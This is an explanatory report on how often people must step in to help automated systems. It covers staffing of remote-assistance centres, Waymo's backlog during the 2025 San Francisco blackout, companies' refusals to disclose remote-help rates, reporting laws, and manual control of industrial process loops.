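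They concluded that remote centres were already much more efficient than safety drivers. The weak point is their estimate of the number of requests, which they based on California's disengagement reports. Waymo had reported 11,154 miles per disengagement and Cruise 5,205. At Waymo's rate, 1,000 cars averaging 10 miles an hour would send about one request an hour. However, a driverless car may ask for advice in many situations that a company would not report as a disengagement in a test. If the cars asked once every 100 miles, the same fleet would send 100 requests an hour. Waymo does not publish its rate of requests, so outsiders can't tell which figure is closer to the real one.

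The timing of requests is a second difficulty. The theory of Daw and colleagues allows for requests that are correlated or vary over the day, but their steady-state staffing formulas assume that requests arrive independently at a constant average rate. The formulas also treat each batch of requests as coming from one car, whereas hundreds of cars can send requests together when a whole district has the same problem.

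### What else changes after the pilot

The figures used to calculate fan-out usually come from a pilot, where the machine gets more help than it will later. Vendor engineers are often on site, and some of their work is never logged as an intervention. If an engineer adjusts the gripper program every evening, the cell runs longer between stops the next day without anyone intervening in its operation. Olsen and Goodrich count such reprogramming as interaction with the robot, and note that the time developers can leave a robot alone may then be a small fraction of the time they spend on it. When the engineers leave after the pilot, the cell may run for less time between stops, and it may be weeks before anyone notices.

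The best operators are also likely to work on the pilot. A company with four people who know the cell well can put one on every shift at the first site, but not at ten sites. If new staff need four minutes per rescue instead of two, the fan-out falls from 8.8 to 4.9. New staff will also straighten fewer crooked parts before the parts cause a stop.

The jobs become more varied as a system is scaled up, because companies tend to start with the products and routes that suit the machine. In the earlier comparison of two sites, raising the share of hard jobs from 10% to 30% nearly doubled site A's rescue rate.

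The effects of these changes multiply. If the cell runs for 10 minutes between stops instead of 15.7 and a rescue takes four minutes instead of two, the fan-out falls to 3.5. At that rate, 100 cells would need 29 attendants per shift instead of the planned 12, before any allowance for waiting.

Scaling up also reveals how much the help costs. During the pilot, the vendor pays its own engineers, and the operator beside the cell may be on the neighbouring line's payroll. If the company charges the cell only for the ten minutes per shift she spends clearing stops, her help costs $5 at $30 an hour, or about one cent for each of 470 parts. With one attendant for every six cells, labour costs about 10 cents per part, because the company also pays for the attendant's time walking and waiting.

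Rules made for a small fleet can create work in a large one. When Waymo's cars first went into service, the company had them ask a person for confirmation in some uncertain situations. This precaution took little human effort when the fleet was small. In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published after a power failure in San Francisco made many cars ask at once, Waymo says it is now refining these rules "to match our current scale".

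### When every machine asks at once

A shared cause can quickly overwhelm a centre that normally has spare capacity. As a simplified example, suppose a company runs 800 delivery robots, each of which sends a question to the centre once every two hours, and a person needs 30 seconds to answer. That is enough work for 3.3 people. The company employs six, so robots wait less than two seconds on average.

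Then something makes each robot ask a question every five minutes. The 800 robots now send 160 questions a minute, and six people can answer 12. Each robot stands still while it waits for an answer. After 15 minutes, about 700 of the 800 are stationary. Eventually, each robot waits about an hour for an answer, drives for five minutes and stops again. Doubling the staff to 12 would keep about 120 robots moving instead of 60. Keeping up would take more than 80 people, who would have almost nothing to do on an ordinary day.

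On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, according to Fortune (2025), and traffic lights went dark in nearly a third of the city. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes a car asks a remote assistant to confirm that it may proceed and waits for the answer. Waymo reported that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog and delayed the answers.

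Waymo (2026) gave the timing in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services in the state. The company detected the first dark signals around noon and said its cars had no notable trouble with them for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests began to rise far above their usual level, and some cars stayed at intersections while they waited. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m.

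At a city hearing in March 2026, covered by The Voice of San Francisco, supervisors learned that Waymo had about 70 remote assistants in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. The report does not make clear how many were on duty on the evening of the blackout. Waymo also declined to give its ratio of remote operators to cars, according to SFCTA, the county transportation authority. Nobody outside the company can therefore work out how close the centre was to its limit before the power failed.

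### Stoppages and cars

Reports differ on how many cars stopped. SFCTA wrote that "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis" stalled. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo had declined to give a number when officials asked in January. Three weeks later, Waymo reported in a filing that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., and that together they had 1,593 *stoppage events*. The figure of more than 1,500 therefore counts stops rather than cars, with an average of almost two stops per car.

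The commission defines a stoppage event as a stop of at least 120 seconds in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. The 1,593 events add up to at least 53 hours of standing still, and probably far more, though Waymo has not disclosed how long they lasted. They did not all happen at dark signals, and Waymo said the count may include stops behind other stationary vehicles or in heavy traffic. It also argued that an expert would have to review each event to be sure the car needed help. This is the same difficulty as separating rescues from other interventions, so dividing 1,593 by the 7,000 crossings would not give a failure rate.

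More than 96% of the stoppages ended with the car driving on by itself. People had to retrieve the car in the rest. The percentage implies at most 63 such cases and SFCTA reports "at least 63", so there were exactly 63 if both figures are right. Some of these cars were already parked out of the way, so people had to remove fewer than 63 roadblocks by hand.

In *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), the agency identified 42 reported incidents involving automated cars between 2 p.m. and midnight that same day, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It warned that the true number was higher because staff had put emergencies before paperwork. Waymo knew of two cases in which emergency crews had moved one of its cars, while the city had records of at least four. Some of the rescue work was therefore missing from Waymo's account because people it did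 not employ had done it.

### Helpers who were needed elsewhere

An emergency that leaves machines needing human help can also occupy the people who would help them. The city's 911 centre received about 40% more calls than on an average day, and the fire department received 58% more. According to SFMTA, dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency crews 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. and spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on these calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo directly.

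The delays affected emergency services. A stopped Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a call. Staff rang the hotline at 5:28 p.m. and again at 5:55, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Another Waymo blocked a fire engine on its way to a fire. The first firefighters reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m. and also had to move a Waymo car before more crews could get through. That was well before requests surged at 5 p.m., so the overload does not explain every problem that day.

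The hotline had failed before. On 8 June 2025, during an earlier activation of the city's emergency centre, dispatchers made five calls totalling 38 minutes without an effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem after the mayor sent a text message. A count of unanswered or slow calls after that day could have shown that the hotline needed more capacity.

Firefighters who move a car cost the robotaxi company nothing, so their work doesn't appear in its cost per ride. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith writes that first responders in cities such as San Francisco and Austin effectively subsidise the development and operation of automated vehicles. At the March hearing, the head of San Francisco's emergency department called its role as "default roadside assistance" untenable. SFCTA reported that Waymo agreed the cars relied too much on first responders.

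### Software, staffing and the order of the queue

Waymo responded mainly by reducing how often its cars ask for help. It can now mark a region as blacked out, which lets the cars cross dark intersections without asking. A Waymo director quoted in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) said that in a regional outage the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". The company also added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, similar to a control chart but in real time.

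In the example of the 800 robots, a change of this kind would help far more than hiring. If each robot requested help every hour during an outage instead of every five minutes, seven people could handle work that would otherwise take more than 80. The drawback in Waymo's case is that nobody checks the crossings its cars used to ask about. Waymo introduced the checks out of caution, and it has not published how often the assistants' answers changed what a car would have done. If the assistants nearly always said yes, the company has removed a bottleneck and lost little, but if they sometimes stopped a car from pulling out in front of traffic, the cars must now handle those cases alone.

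Philip Koopman, an expert on automated-vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars, because Waymo could not deal with so many cars needing help at once. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the trouble started. By Waymo's own times, it did so 55 minutes after the surge began, which is long if a queue can immobilise most of a fleet in 15. Waymo's representatives told the supervisors that they had wanted passengers to reach their destinations, and that the utility's forecasts for restoring power had been too optimistic. Suspending rides also doesn't clear the streets at once, since cars heading for the depot still have to cross dark intersections. Reports to the city peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after the suspension.

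Koopman's division between software and management is less clear than it sounds. A software rule made the cars send questions to the assistants, but keeping that rule while the fleet grew was a management decision. More assistants or fewer questions would have shortened the queue.

Within days of the outage, Smith offered several explanations, which he labelled speculation. The cars might have lost their wireless connection or rejected the assistants' advice. Or Waymo might have lacked a good way to sort, queue and reassign requests once they exceeded its capacity, which could make delays compound beyond what a shortage of assistants alone would cause. The company's later account of a backlog fits this last explanation best, and SFCTA reported that Waymo has since created a triage-type system for setting priorities.

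The order of answers matters because robotaxis can block one another. If the first car at an intersection is waiting for an answer, answering the three behind it achieves nothing. In the interference model, a stopped machine makes no further demands, but a stopped car can block others, which may then request help too. Smith pointed out that clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars first, which may be difficult for a company that treats each car as independent.

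A rule for blackouts may not help in the next emergency. Koopman gives the example of an earthquake, which could block roads and cut communications as well as power, leaving cars unable to follow their usual routes or reach an assistant. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), he and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, call for extra permit requirements once a fleet passes a certain size. Cummings also wants companies to have backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. SFMTA asked for emergency plans that grow with the fleet, and for companies to test them in exercises with the city. Such an exercise could measure how many cars the assistants and retrieval crews can free in an hour when all the cars call for help at once, which can't be determined from averages on ordinary days.

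## Robotaxis and the undisclosed frequency of remote help

Outsiders don't know how often, on average, remote staff help robotaxis on ordinary days either. In 2026 a US senator asked seven companies for this figure, and none gave it. For years the nearest public substitute was California's count of *disengagements* (switches to human driving) during testing, but it was a poor one, and the state has now dropped it.

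### What California's disengagement reports counted

Companies that tested automated cars on California's roads had to report each year how often the cars left automated mode. The *Final Statement of Reasons* for the rules that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted in April 2026 describes the old requirement as covering any deactivation of automated mode, including precautionary and routine ones.

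This made comparisons between companies unreliable. Suppose two companies each test the same model of car for 10,000 miles, and each has two failures that force the test driver to take over. One company also tells its drivers to take over whenever they see a fire engine, which happens 18 times. It reports 20 disengagements and the other reports two, so the more cautious company's car appears ten times worse. Differences in roads distort the figures too, just as an unequal mix of easy and hard jobs distorted the comparison between two robot sites.

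The reports had two larger gaps as a measure of remote help. They covered only testing, so a company carrying passengers under a deployment permit did not have to report disengagements on those trips. And a driverless car stays in automated mode when it requests advice from a remote assistant, so these requests did not count as disengagements, however frequent they were.

Figures from Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, show how much the rates of disengagements and remote sessions can differ. Daw and colleagues based their staffing estimates partly on Cruise's report of one disengagement every 5,205 miles. In 2023 Cruise confirmed that its driverless cars opened a remote session every four to five miles, more than a thousand times as often. The ratio is rough because the figures come from different years and different kinds of operation. But for 1,000 cars averaging 10 miles an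 hour, the first figure implies about two requests an hour and the second between 2,000 and 2,500, so a support centre staffed for the first rate would be far too small for the second.

### Why the state dropped them

The DMV wrote that it no longer considered disengagements the most meaningful measure of how safely an automated system performs. Companies had argued that test drivers often take over for discretionary or routine reasons, and that other measures relate more directly to safety. They had an obvious interest in the outcome, but the example of the fire engines suggests their argument had some merit.

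The new testing rules replace the disengagement report with several others:

| New report | What the company reports |
|---|---|
| System failures, in testing with a driver | Each time a test driver takes over because a malfunction or degradation keeps the system from driving reliably |
| Immobilisations, in driverless testing | Each time a driverless car becomes immobilised, with the time and place |
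| Miles travelled | Monthly miles in automated mode under each type of testing permit |
| Hard braking | Each time a car brakes harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and slows by at least 3 metres per second, on roads with a limit of 35 mph or more |

The monthly mileage is useful because it allows a rate to be calculated. The system-failure report is harder to assess because it depends on why the driver took over. California used to count interventions, and it now counts something closer to takeovers that were needed because the system failed. If a driver takes the wheel because the car is drifting towards a kerb, the company has to judge whether the system was failing or the driver was being careful. Two companies can therefore still report different numbers for the same behaviour, though the count now includes less routine activity.

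None of these reports counts remote advice. When the DMV refers to manual intervention in immobilisations, it means driving by a person in the car or, if the car has no manual controls, support from a remote driver. The department had proposed that companies describe how many people retrieve stranded cars, where they are based and how fast they respond. It withdrew the proposal after companies objected that this information changes with their operations. It also dropped a plan to issue individual permits to remote assistants, because they do not drive.

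### What Cruise disclosed in 2023

In November 2023, a month after a serious collision led Cruise to ground its fleet, the New York Times reported that Cruise's staff intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. Kyle Vogt, the company's chief executive, replied on the forum Hacker News that people assisted the cars 2 to 4% of the time on average. A spokesperson then said that there was one remote session every four to five miles and that Cruise typically had one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars, according to Gizmodo's *Cruise Robotaxis Require Remote Human Assistance Every 4 to 5 Miles*.

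Vogt argued that this was already low enough that there wasn't "a huge cost benefit to optimizing much further", and that human review was very useful in certain situations. He had held this view before the controversy. According to Popular Science's *CEO of self-driving car company admits that humans may always be part*, he answered "Why?" when an interviewer asked whether Cruise could ever do without remote oversight.

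Cruise's numbers are consistent with each other. A car averaging 10 miles an hour takes 24 to 30 minutes to cover four to five miles, and 2 to 4% of that time is 29 to 72 seconds, a plausible length for an average session. If 15 to 20 cars each need help 2 to 4% of the time, they would keep one assistant busy for 30 to 80% of a shift. The simple fan-out formula would allow 25 to 50 such cars per assistant, so Cruise had left some room for simultaneous requests.

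They also support Vogt on cost, at least for the assistants. At the $30 hourly wage invented for the factory attendant, one assistant shared among 15 to 20 cars costs $1.50 to $2 per car-hour, compared with $30 for a driver in every car. Improving the software further could save at most $2 per car-hour.

The replies were sharply divided. In *Could Cruise be the Theranos of AI?*, Gary Marcus compared the company with Theranos, the blood-testing firm whose founder promised investors a technology she did not have. He wrote that no commercial product could make a profit if it needed remote operators nearly that often, and credited the roboticist Rodney Brooks with pointing out that the word "autonomous" barely applied. Missy Cummings told Marcus that remote operators could be the "dark secret" of the whole industry. In *Cruise Reports Lots Of Human Oversight Of Robotaxis, Is That Bad?*, Brad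 Templeton, writing as brad (2023), replied that the help was not about safety and did not hurt the business's prospects.

The figures for remote assistants support Templeton on profit. Marcus relied partly on another number from the Times, an operations staff of 1.5 workers per vehicle, and treated these people as remote operators, but most of them can't have been. It takes about 4.2 people working 40 hours a week to fill one position around the clock, so one position for every 15 to 20 cars comes to between 0.2 and 0.3 workers per car. The rest must have had other jobs, such as maintaining or retrieving the cars. A staff of 1.5 per vehicle is still a large payroll for a driverless service, and a company deciding whether to expand would have to include it, but remote advice accounts for little of it.

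Whether the cars could fairly be called "autonomous" depends on what happened in the sessions. In a longer comment reproduced in Teslarati's *Cruise CEO explains robotaxi fleet's human remote assistance system*, Vogt said that the Times's figure counted sessions the cars opened. He said many ended before a person looked, because the cars requested help before it was clear they needed it. Many others were quick confirmations, and some involved guiding the car through a tricky situation. Marcus had already written that the interventions might be for minor things and that nobody outside Cruise yet knew what the numbers referred to.

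Vogt did not say how many sessions a person answered, or how many changed what the car did. One session every four to five miles is therefore a rate of requests, and the intervention rate was lower by an unknown amount. If requests came at random, a five-mile ride had about a two-in-three chance of including at least one. The other published figure, help for 2 to 4% of the time, makes requests seem much rarer than that.

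### Seven companies and one question

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts wrote to seven companies that operate automated vehicles. He asked how often they started remote sessions, for example per mile or per trip, and in what proportion of those sessions human input changed the vehicle's driving plan. These questions were better than the one Cruise had answered because they separated requests from interventions.

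Nobody answered either half with a number. Gerardo Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, wrote that the frequency varies and that his company, which runs driverless trucks, was confident in its approach. The other six were no more forthcoming:

| Company | What it disclosed about frequency | Reason for withholding the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | It varies | Operational details are sensitive and proprietary; offered a briefing |
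| May Mobility | It is continually changing | Confidential; without standard definitions the numbers are not comparable and could mislead |
| Motional | The share of requests that concern unusual static obstacles has fallen | None |
| Nuro | Nothing | Details could create security vulnerabilities, compromise privacy or reveal proprietary information |
| Tesla | Nothing; it left the question out | Some of the senator's questions would reveal trade secrets |
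| Waymo | Requests per mile have fallen | Trade secrets; the raw number is not material |
| Zoox | Nothing | None |

May's objection about definitions has some merit. Waymo's cars start each exchange with an agent, while May wrote that its own team "initiates sessions". If that wording is accurate, a count of requests from vehicles would miss some of May's help but none of Waymo's. But a regulator could solve this by defining a session, and a company could publish its own figures over time without comparing itself with others. May also warned that past results do not indicate future performance, but investment funds publish their past results with the same warning.

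Motional was the only company to offer a trend with numbers. In 2022 about 90% of its remote interactions helped a car around an unusual static obstacle, and now about 6% do. Motional presents this as a sign of better software, which it probably is, but the percentages don't show whether its cars need help less often overall. Suppose there were 100 interactions per 1,000 miles in 2022, 90 of them for obstacles. The total would now be fewer than 11 if the other ten had stayed constant, but 1,500 if the 90 had stayed constant and other requests had multiplied.

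Trade secrecy is a reasonable reason to leave the figure out of a public letter, since competitors could use it to judge how mature a company's software is and how cheaply the company can expand. It is a weaker reason to withhold the figure from regulators, who already handle confidential material. Waymo and Aurora both offered further discussion. Cruise had published its own figure, though only under pressure.

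*Remote Back Seat Operators*, the report on the investigation from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, lists the seven refusals as its first finding. In response to the office's follow-up questions, four companies gave figures for *latency*, the delay in communication between vehicle and assistant, but still none for frequency. The report concludes that the refusals hide the vehicles' "true level of autonomy". The missing number matters, but the refusals are not evidence that it is high, because a company whose cars seldom need remote help would also have commercial reasons not to tell its rivals.

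### Waymo's reasons for not publishing

Waymo gave by far the most detailed defence of not disclosing how often its cars request help. Its head of operations, Ryan McNamara, said in the company's reply that cars ask for help in ambiguous situations even when they could confidently proceed, and keep making their own decisions while they wait. According to the reply, the cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an agent answers, and some requests have little to do with driving, such as checking whether the car is clean. Waymo also said that requests per mile have fallen substantially as the software has improved, and that it expects them to keep falling. It therefore considers the raw number "not material to understanding the performance of the ADS" (automated driving system).

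Much of this is sound. A request that nobody answers is not an intervention, so if cars resolve 95 of every 100 requests on their own, counting requests overstates human help twentyfold. The count also depends on how early engineers set the cars to ask. Publishing only the raw count could do harm, because a company could lower it by making cars ask less often, including when human advice would have been useful. Waymo didn't make this last argument, but it is better than the one about trade secrets.

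However, even if the number of requests for remote help is immaterial to how well a car drives, it can still determine how many people the service needs. Waymo tracks its requests by city, time of day, and projected trips and mileage, and says it does so to ensure adequate staffing. Outsiders need the same figures to judge whether the service can grow without a matching growth in staff.

Waymo also withheld the proportion of sessions that alter the car's plan, which Markey had asked for in the second half of his question. If that proportion is very low, publishing it would reassure people more than the phrase "vast majority" does, and would reveal less about Waymo's operations than a count of requests per mile.

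A request that resolves itself may still take up an agent's time if she opens it and looks through the cameras before the car drives on without her intervention. Waymo did not separate these requests from ones that nobody opened. A falling rate of requests per mile also does not necessarily mean less work overall. If requests per mile halve while the fleet drives four times as far, agents receive twice as many requests.

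In 2025 an outside certification company, TÜV SÜD, audited Waymo's remote-assistance programme. It visited a facility for several days and checked whether the agents' work met the definition of remote assistance rather than remote driving. According to Waymo, the audit confirmed that its practices followed the industry's guidance. The audit is useful evidence about what the agents do and how Waymo trains them, but Waymo does not mention any measurement of how often they help.

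### What 70 agents and four million miles can show

Waymo does publish enough for a rough calculation. In February 2026 it had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any given time, and its cars drove more than four million miles a week. Seventy agents on duty for all 168 hours of a week make 11,760 agent-hours, so

4,000,000 miles / 11,760 agent-hours ≈ 340 miles per agent-hour.

If agents spent every minute in sessions of 30 seconds, each would handle 120 an hour, or one for every 2.8 miles the fleet drives. That is more often than Cruise's cars asked for help. But agents also wait between requests, and nobody outside Waymo knows for how long. In general,

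miles per session = 340 × session length in seconds / (3,600 × share of time busy).

The table shows the result for a range of guesses.

| Average session | Always busy | Busy half the time | Busy 10% of the time | Busy 2% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.9 miles | 1.9 miles | 9 miles | 47 miles |
| 30 seconds | 2.8 miles | 5.7 miles | 28 miles | 142 miles |
| 2 minutes | 11 miles | 23 miles | 113 miles | 567 miles |

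The highest and lowest figures in the table differ by a factor of 600, but some cells are less plausible than others. If agents were always busy, their queue would keep growing, but Waymo reports that an answer takes seconds on average. Agents who worked only 2% of the time would be expensive, although a company might accept that to keep waits short or to prepare for an emergency. The bottom row is also less likely, because Waymo says a typical interaction lasts only seconds. The most plausible cells still range from a few miles to well over a hundred.

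Two further unknowns widen the range. The 70 agents include Waymo's Event Response Team, whose members deal with collisions, police and towing. If half of the 70 did only that work, the remaining agents would each cover 680 miles of driving an hour, and every distance in the table would double. The table also includes only sessions that take up an agent's time. If nine out of ten requests are resolved before anyone opens them, one session every 28 miles means one request every 2.8 miles.

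The calculation at least rules out the suspicion that people secretly drive Waymo's cars remotely. At an assumed average of 15 miles an hour, four million miles a week would put about 1,600 cars on the road at any time, too many for 70 agents to drive. Even if the agents never paused, they could spend only about 10.6 seconds on each mile, which takes a car four minutes at that speed. A car could therefore have an agent's full attention for at most 4.4% of its driving time.

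A comparison with Cruise is less certain. One assistant for every 15 to 20 Cruise cars at 10 miles an hour works out to 150 to 200 miles per assistant-hour, about half of Waymo's 340. Waymo's cars may need less help per mile than Cruise's did, they may use faster roads, or Waymo may keep its agents busier. The public figures aren't detailed enough to distinguish between these explanations.

To show how often its cars get remote help, Waymo would have to publish four totals for the same period: help requests, requests that an agent opened, answers that changed what a car did, and the time agents spent handling requests. Together with the miles driven, these would give the intervention rate and the staffing it requires. Waymo already has the data because it logs every interaction between an agent and a vehicle.

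### When the help does harm

A remote assistant can also make a car drive worse than it would have alone. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites a case examined by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. A Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. A simple count of interventions would include this incorrect answer along with the useful ones.

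All seven companies had assured the senator that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. The school-bus case shows that this protection has limits. Waymo described a car that delayed taking a suggested path because the car itself had detected a cyclist about to cross it. But when a car needs a person's help to interpret a scene, it has much less information to check the answer against.

Markey's office asked whether the assistant held a US driver's licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information. Its report leaves both questions unanswered. On a normal connection, the distance to an overseas centre seems unlikely to explain outdated information. Waymo's median one-way delay is 150 milliseconds to its US centres and 250 milliseconds to those abroad, while a complete answer takes seconds. Knowledge of local rules is a more serious concern, because about half of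 Waymo's agents work in the Philippines and need only a licence valid there. Waymo does, however, train them on the road rules where its cars operate.

Tesla's remote operators can give advice and, as a last resort, take direct control of a car that is stationary or barely moving and drive it at up to 10 miles an hour. Tesla argues that this moves a badly placed car promptly, without waiting for a first responder or a field technician. Waymo's agents have a more limited tool, which prompts a stopped car to move onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 miles an hour. Waymo told Markey that nobody had used this tool outside training.

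Tesla's cars have crashed while remote operators were driving them, but Tesla has not published the total number of remote drives, so outsiders cannot calculate a crash rate. One crash in 50 remote drives would be alarming, while one in 50,000 might be acceptable at such low speeds. Even if the rate were known, comparing it with the rate for ordinary driving would be unfair, because operators take over only when everything else has failed and start from awkward positions that ordinary driving seldom involves. A fairer comparison is with the risk of leaving the car where it is until someone arrives.

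Motional reported that remote assistance had never contributed to a crash or near-miss, but it did not give the number of remote assistance sessions. Without that number, readers cannot use the rule of three to calculate an upper limit on the risk.

It is also impossible to tell whether the school-bus error was rare. Waymo's agents would handle about 140,000 sessions a week if there were one every 28 miles, and about 7,000 if there were one every 567 miles. The number of other wrong answers is unknown too, because most would not cause an incident like the one with the school bus. Waymo presumably has a good idea of the error rate, since it audits sessions and suspends the certification of agents who make mistakes until they have retrained.

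### What the law requires companies to report

Markey's office found no federal standards for remote assistance. Manufacturers must report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and several of the seven companies referred the senator to those reports. But crash reports don't cover a car that passes a school bus without hitting anything, or the thousands of remote sessions that ended well. Zoox operates under a federal exemption with its own reporting requirements, but it did not tell Markey whether it must report how often its cars receive remote help.

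The federal government has so far focused on emergencies. The law firm Holland & Knight reviews the recent measures in Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026). In July 2026 NHTSA wrote to developers about "a clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with first responders and told them to prioritise fixing it. The Department of Transportation's national strategy, published in September, announces future rules but creates no binding duties. A House bill from Representative Kevin Mullin would require an emergency hotline, standard guides for emergency crews and minimum performance standards. None of these measures, as the firm describes them, would require a company to report how often people help its vehicles.

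Markey's report calls for "clear safety benchmarks" before companies expand further. It does not propose a bill or specify what companies should have to report, even though its first complaint is that they do not disclose how often their vehicles receive remote help.

California has gone further, and since July 2026 it has required companies with driverless cars to answer a dedicated emergency line within 30 seconds. That rule could have helped San Francisco's dispatchers during the blackout. Senate Bill 1246, which CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026) lists as Chapter 1021 of that year's statutes, became law on 30 September 2026, and most of its requirements take effect in July 2028. Companies will have to send technicians to immobilised vehicles, and cities will be able to seek penalties of up to $10,000 for each vehicle that blocks emergency crews for more than 30 minutes.

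While the bill was before the legislature, *No Driver, No Oversight?*, from Senator Cortese's office, promised public monthly reports and an end to "one person monitoring dozens of vehicles with no accountability". Under the final law, according to Legal 500, companies report to the DMV every quarter, and the DMV publishes summary statistics for each manufacturer. The records cover technicians' response times, immobilisations, obstructions, crashes, emergency events, requests from emergency officials, and responses to fleetwide failures. They would be a great improvement on the patchy figures from the blackout and should show how often remote help was not enough, but they do not include sessions in which it worked.

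The summary also mentions no limit on how many cars each assistant can handle. It does state that remote drivers must work in the United States and hold a licence valid in California, but Waymo's agents in the Philippines give advice and do not drive.

One provision comes close to covering how often cars need remote help. It requires companies to maintain enough communications capacity for the maximum number of remote sessions that could run at once. To work out that maximum, a company has to know how many requests its cars send at the busiest moments and how long people take to handle them. Neither figure is among the quarterly records that Holland & Knight lists.

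## Robots and control systems in factories, warehouses and laboratories

Oil refineries, chemical plants and power stations can usually count interventions from existing records, because their control systems already log most of what operators do. *Workflow mining of operator audit trails*, by Schmidt, Gärtler and colleagues at the equipment maker ABB, explains that most process plants keep a *historian*, a central database of sensor readings and events. It usually includes an audit trail of setpoint changes, valve movements and other manual actions. Plants seldom analyse this trail, partly because of its size. One medium-sized power plant generated about 80 million events a year, with operators' actions mixed in with alarms and other messages.

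### When operators do the controller's work

In a control loop, a sensor measures something, such as the level in a tank, and a controller moves a valve to bring the reading closer to a target, the *setpoint*. In manual mode, the operator positions the valve instead. The data historian normally stores each loop's mode under its own label, so an analyst can look up when a person was controlling the valve, as *Data Quality Over Quantity* (2022) explains.

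The share of time in manual mode is the simplest measure, but it misses a lot. Here are three invented loops over an eight-hour shift:

| | Time in manual | Mode changes | Valve moves by hand | Setpoint changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop A | 100% | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| Loop B | 4% | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| Loop C | 0% | 0 | 0 | 60 |

Loop A's operator has stopped using the controller and runs the loop by hand. Loop B's operator takes over 20 times, for a minute each time. Loop C never leaves automatic mode, but its operator changes the setpoint whenever the valve should open or close further, so the controller does little more than relay the operator's adjustments. The analyst should exclude setpoint changes that are ordinary production work, such as starting a new grade of paper.

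*When Operators Become the Controller* (Control Station, 2026) adds up mode switches, setpoint changes in automatic mode and valve moves in manual mode. Control Station sells monitoring software, but its definition is clear and easy to apply. The total is 25 for loop A and 60 each for loops B and C. However, each takeover of loop B counts as three actions (a switch to manual, a valve move and a switch back), so merging the actions in each takeover leaves 20 interventions for that loop. Schmidt and colleagues merge actions that happen close together in time, but they were still working out how long the gap between two interventions should be.

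The mode label can also show incorrectly who is in control. Some loops work in pairs. For example, a temperature controller may set the target for a flow controller. If an operator switches the flow controller to manual, the temperature controller may still show automatic even though its output no longer has an effect. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *Troubleshooting Process Control Problems* therefore recommends checking the controller's status as well as its mode.

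### How common manual control is

The largest survey here dates from around 2000, when Honeywell collected data on 26,000 PID controllers, the standard type, across many continuous process industries. *Increasing Customer Value of Industrial Control Performance Monitoring*, by Desborough and Miller, reports that only 32% performed acceptably or better. Another 36% were in "open loop", meaning that for more than 30% of the data the controller was in manual mode or its output was stuck at a limit.

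That 36% doesn't measure how often people step in, because a controller can also be stuck when its valve is already fully open, as in Bainbridge's example of the clogging pipe, and some loops are meant to be in manual, such as a bypass used only during startup. Elsewhere, Desborough and Miller write that operators had turned off automatic control on almost 30% of the sampled controllers. They worked for Honeywell, which had a commercial interest in showing that plants needed better monitoring. The survey can't show how plants perform today, but it does show that plants don't always use the automatic controllers they install.

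They also wrote that operators make hundreds of interventions in a shift, and that one control engineer typically looks after 200 to 400 controllers. This helps explain why loops stay in manual mode for years. Researchers have since developed many methods for finding bad loops, but when Bauer, Horch and colleagues (2016) surveyed people who use them for *The current state of control loop performance monitoring*, they named organisational issues and access to data among the possible obstacles.

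Operators at ISP Marl, a German chemical plant, had to watch two distillation columns, which separate liquids by boiling, almost constantly. In spring 2013 the automation company Yokogawa analysed several weeks of the plant's data. Yokogawa's *Enhancing Automation Performance Reduces Operator Stress* reports that each operator switched between automatic and manual control about 65 times a day, compared with an average of about 40 at similar plants and 10 or fewer at the best quarter of them. A few control loops caused between a quarter and a third of all interventions. Engineers then retuned the controls, and by October 2014 the shift manager said the job was far less stressful.

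Yokogawa, which sold the service, does not report the number of switches after the work, so the size of the improvement is unknown. The weather affects the columns' air coolers, so a fair comparison would use the same season before and after the work. Comparisons between plants should use total switches as well as switches per operator. Three operators who each make 65 switches a day make 195 in total, while six who each make 40 make 240, so the second plant needs more help even though its operators are less busy.

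### What the plant's log cannot show

A count of interventions from the historian is weak evidence of whether they worked. In *Managing the unexpected* (2025), Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues had 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, take over from failed automatic functions in three scenarios in a simulated formaldehyde plant. According to the researchers' statistical model, about 99% succeeded in the easiest scenario. In the hardest, which came with a flood of alarms, between 22% and 52% succeeded, depending on their alarm system and instructions. A log of mode changes would show a takeover in both scenarios.

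The experiment also tested which logged data predict failure. The model predicted the outcome correctly in 89.5% of trials, compared with about 72% for predicting success every time. The number of alarms was the best predictor, but it partly reflects mistakes the operator has already made. How quickly operators switched to manual control had no detectable connection with success, so a plant shouldn't treat a fast takeover as evidence of a good one.

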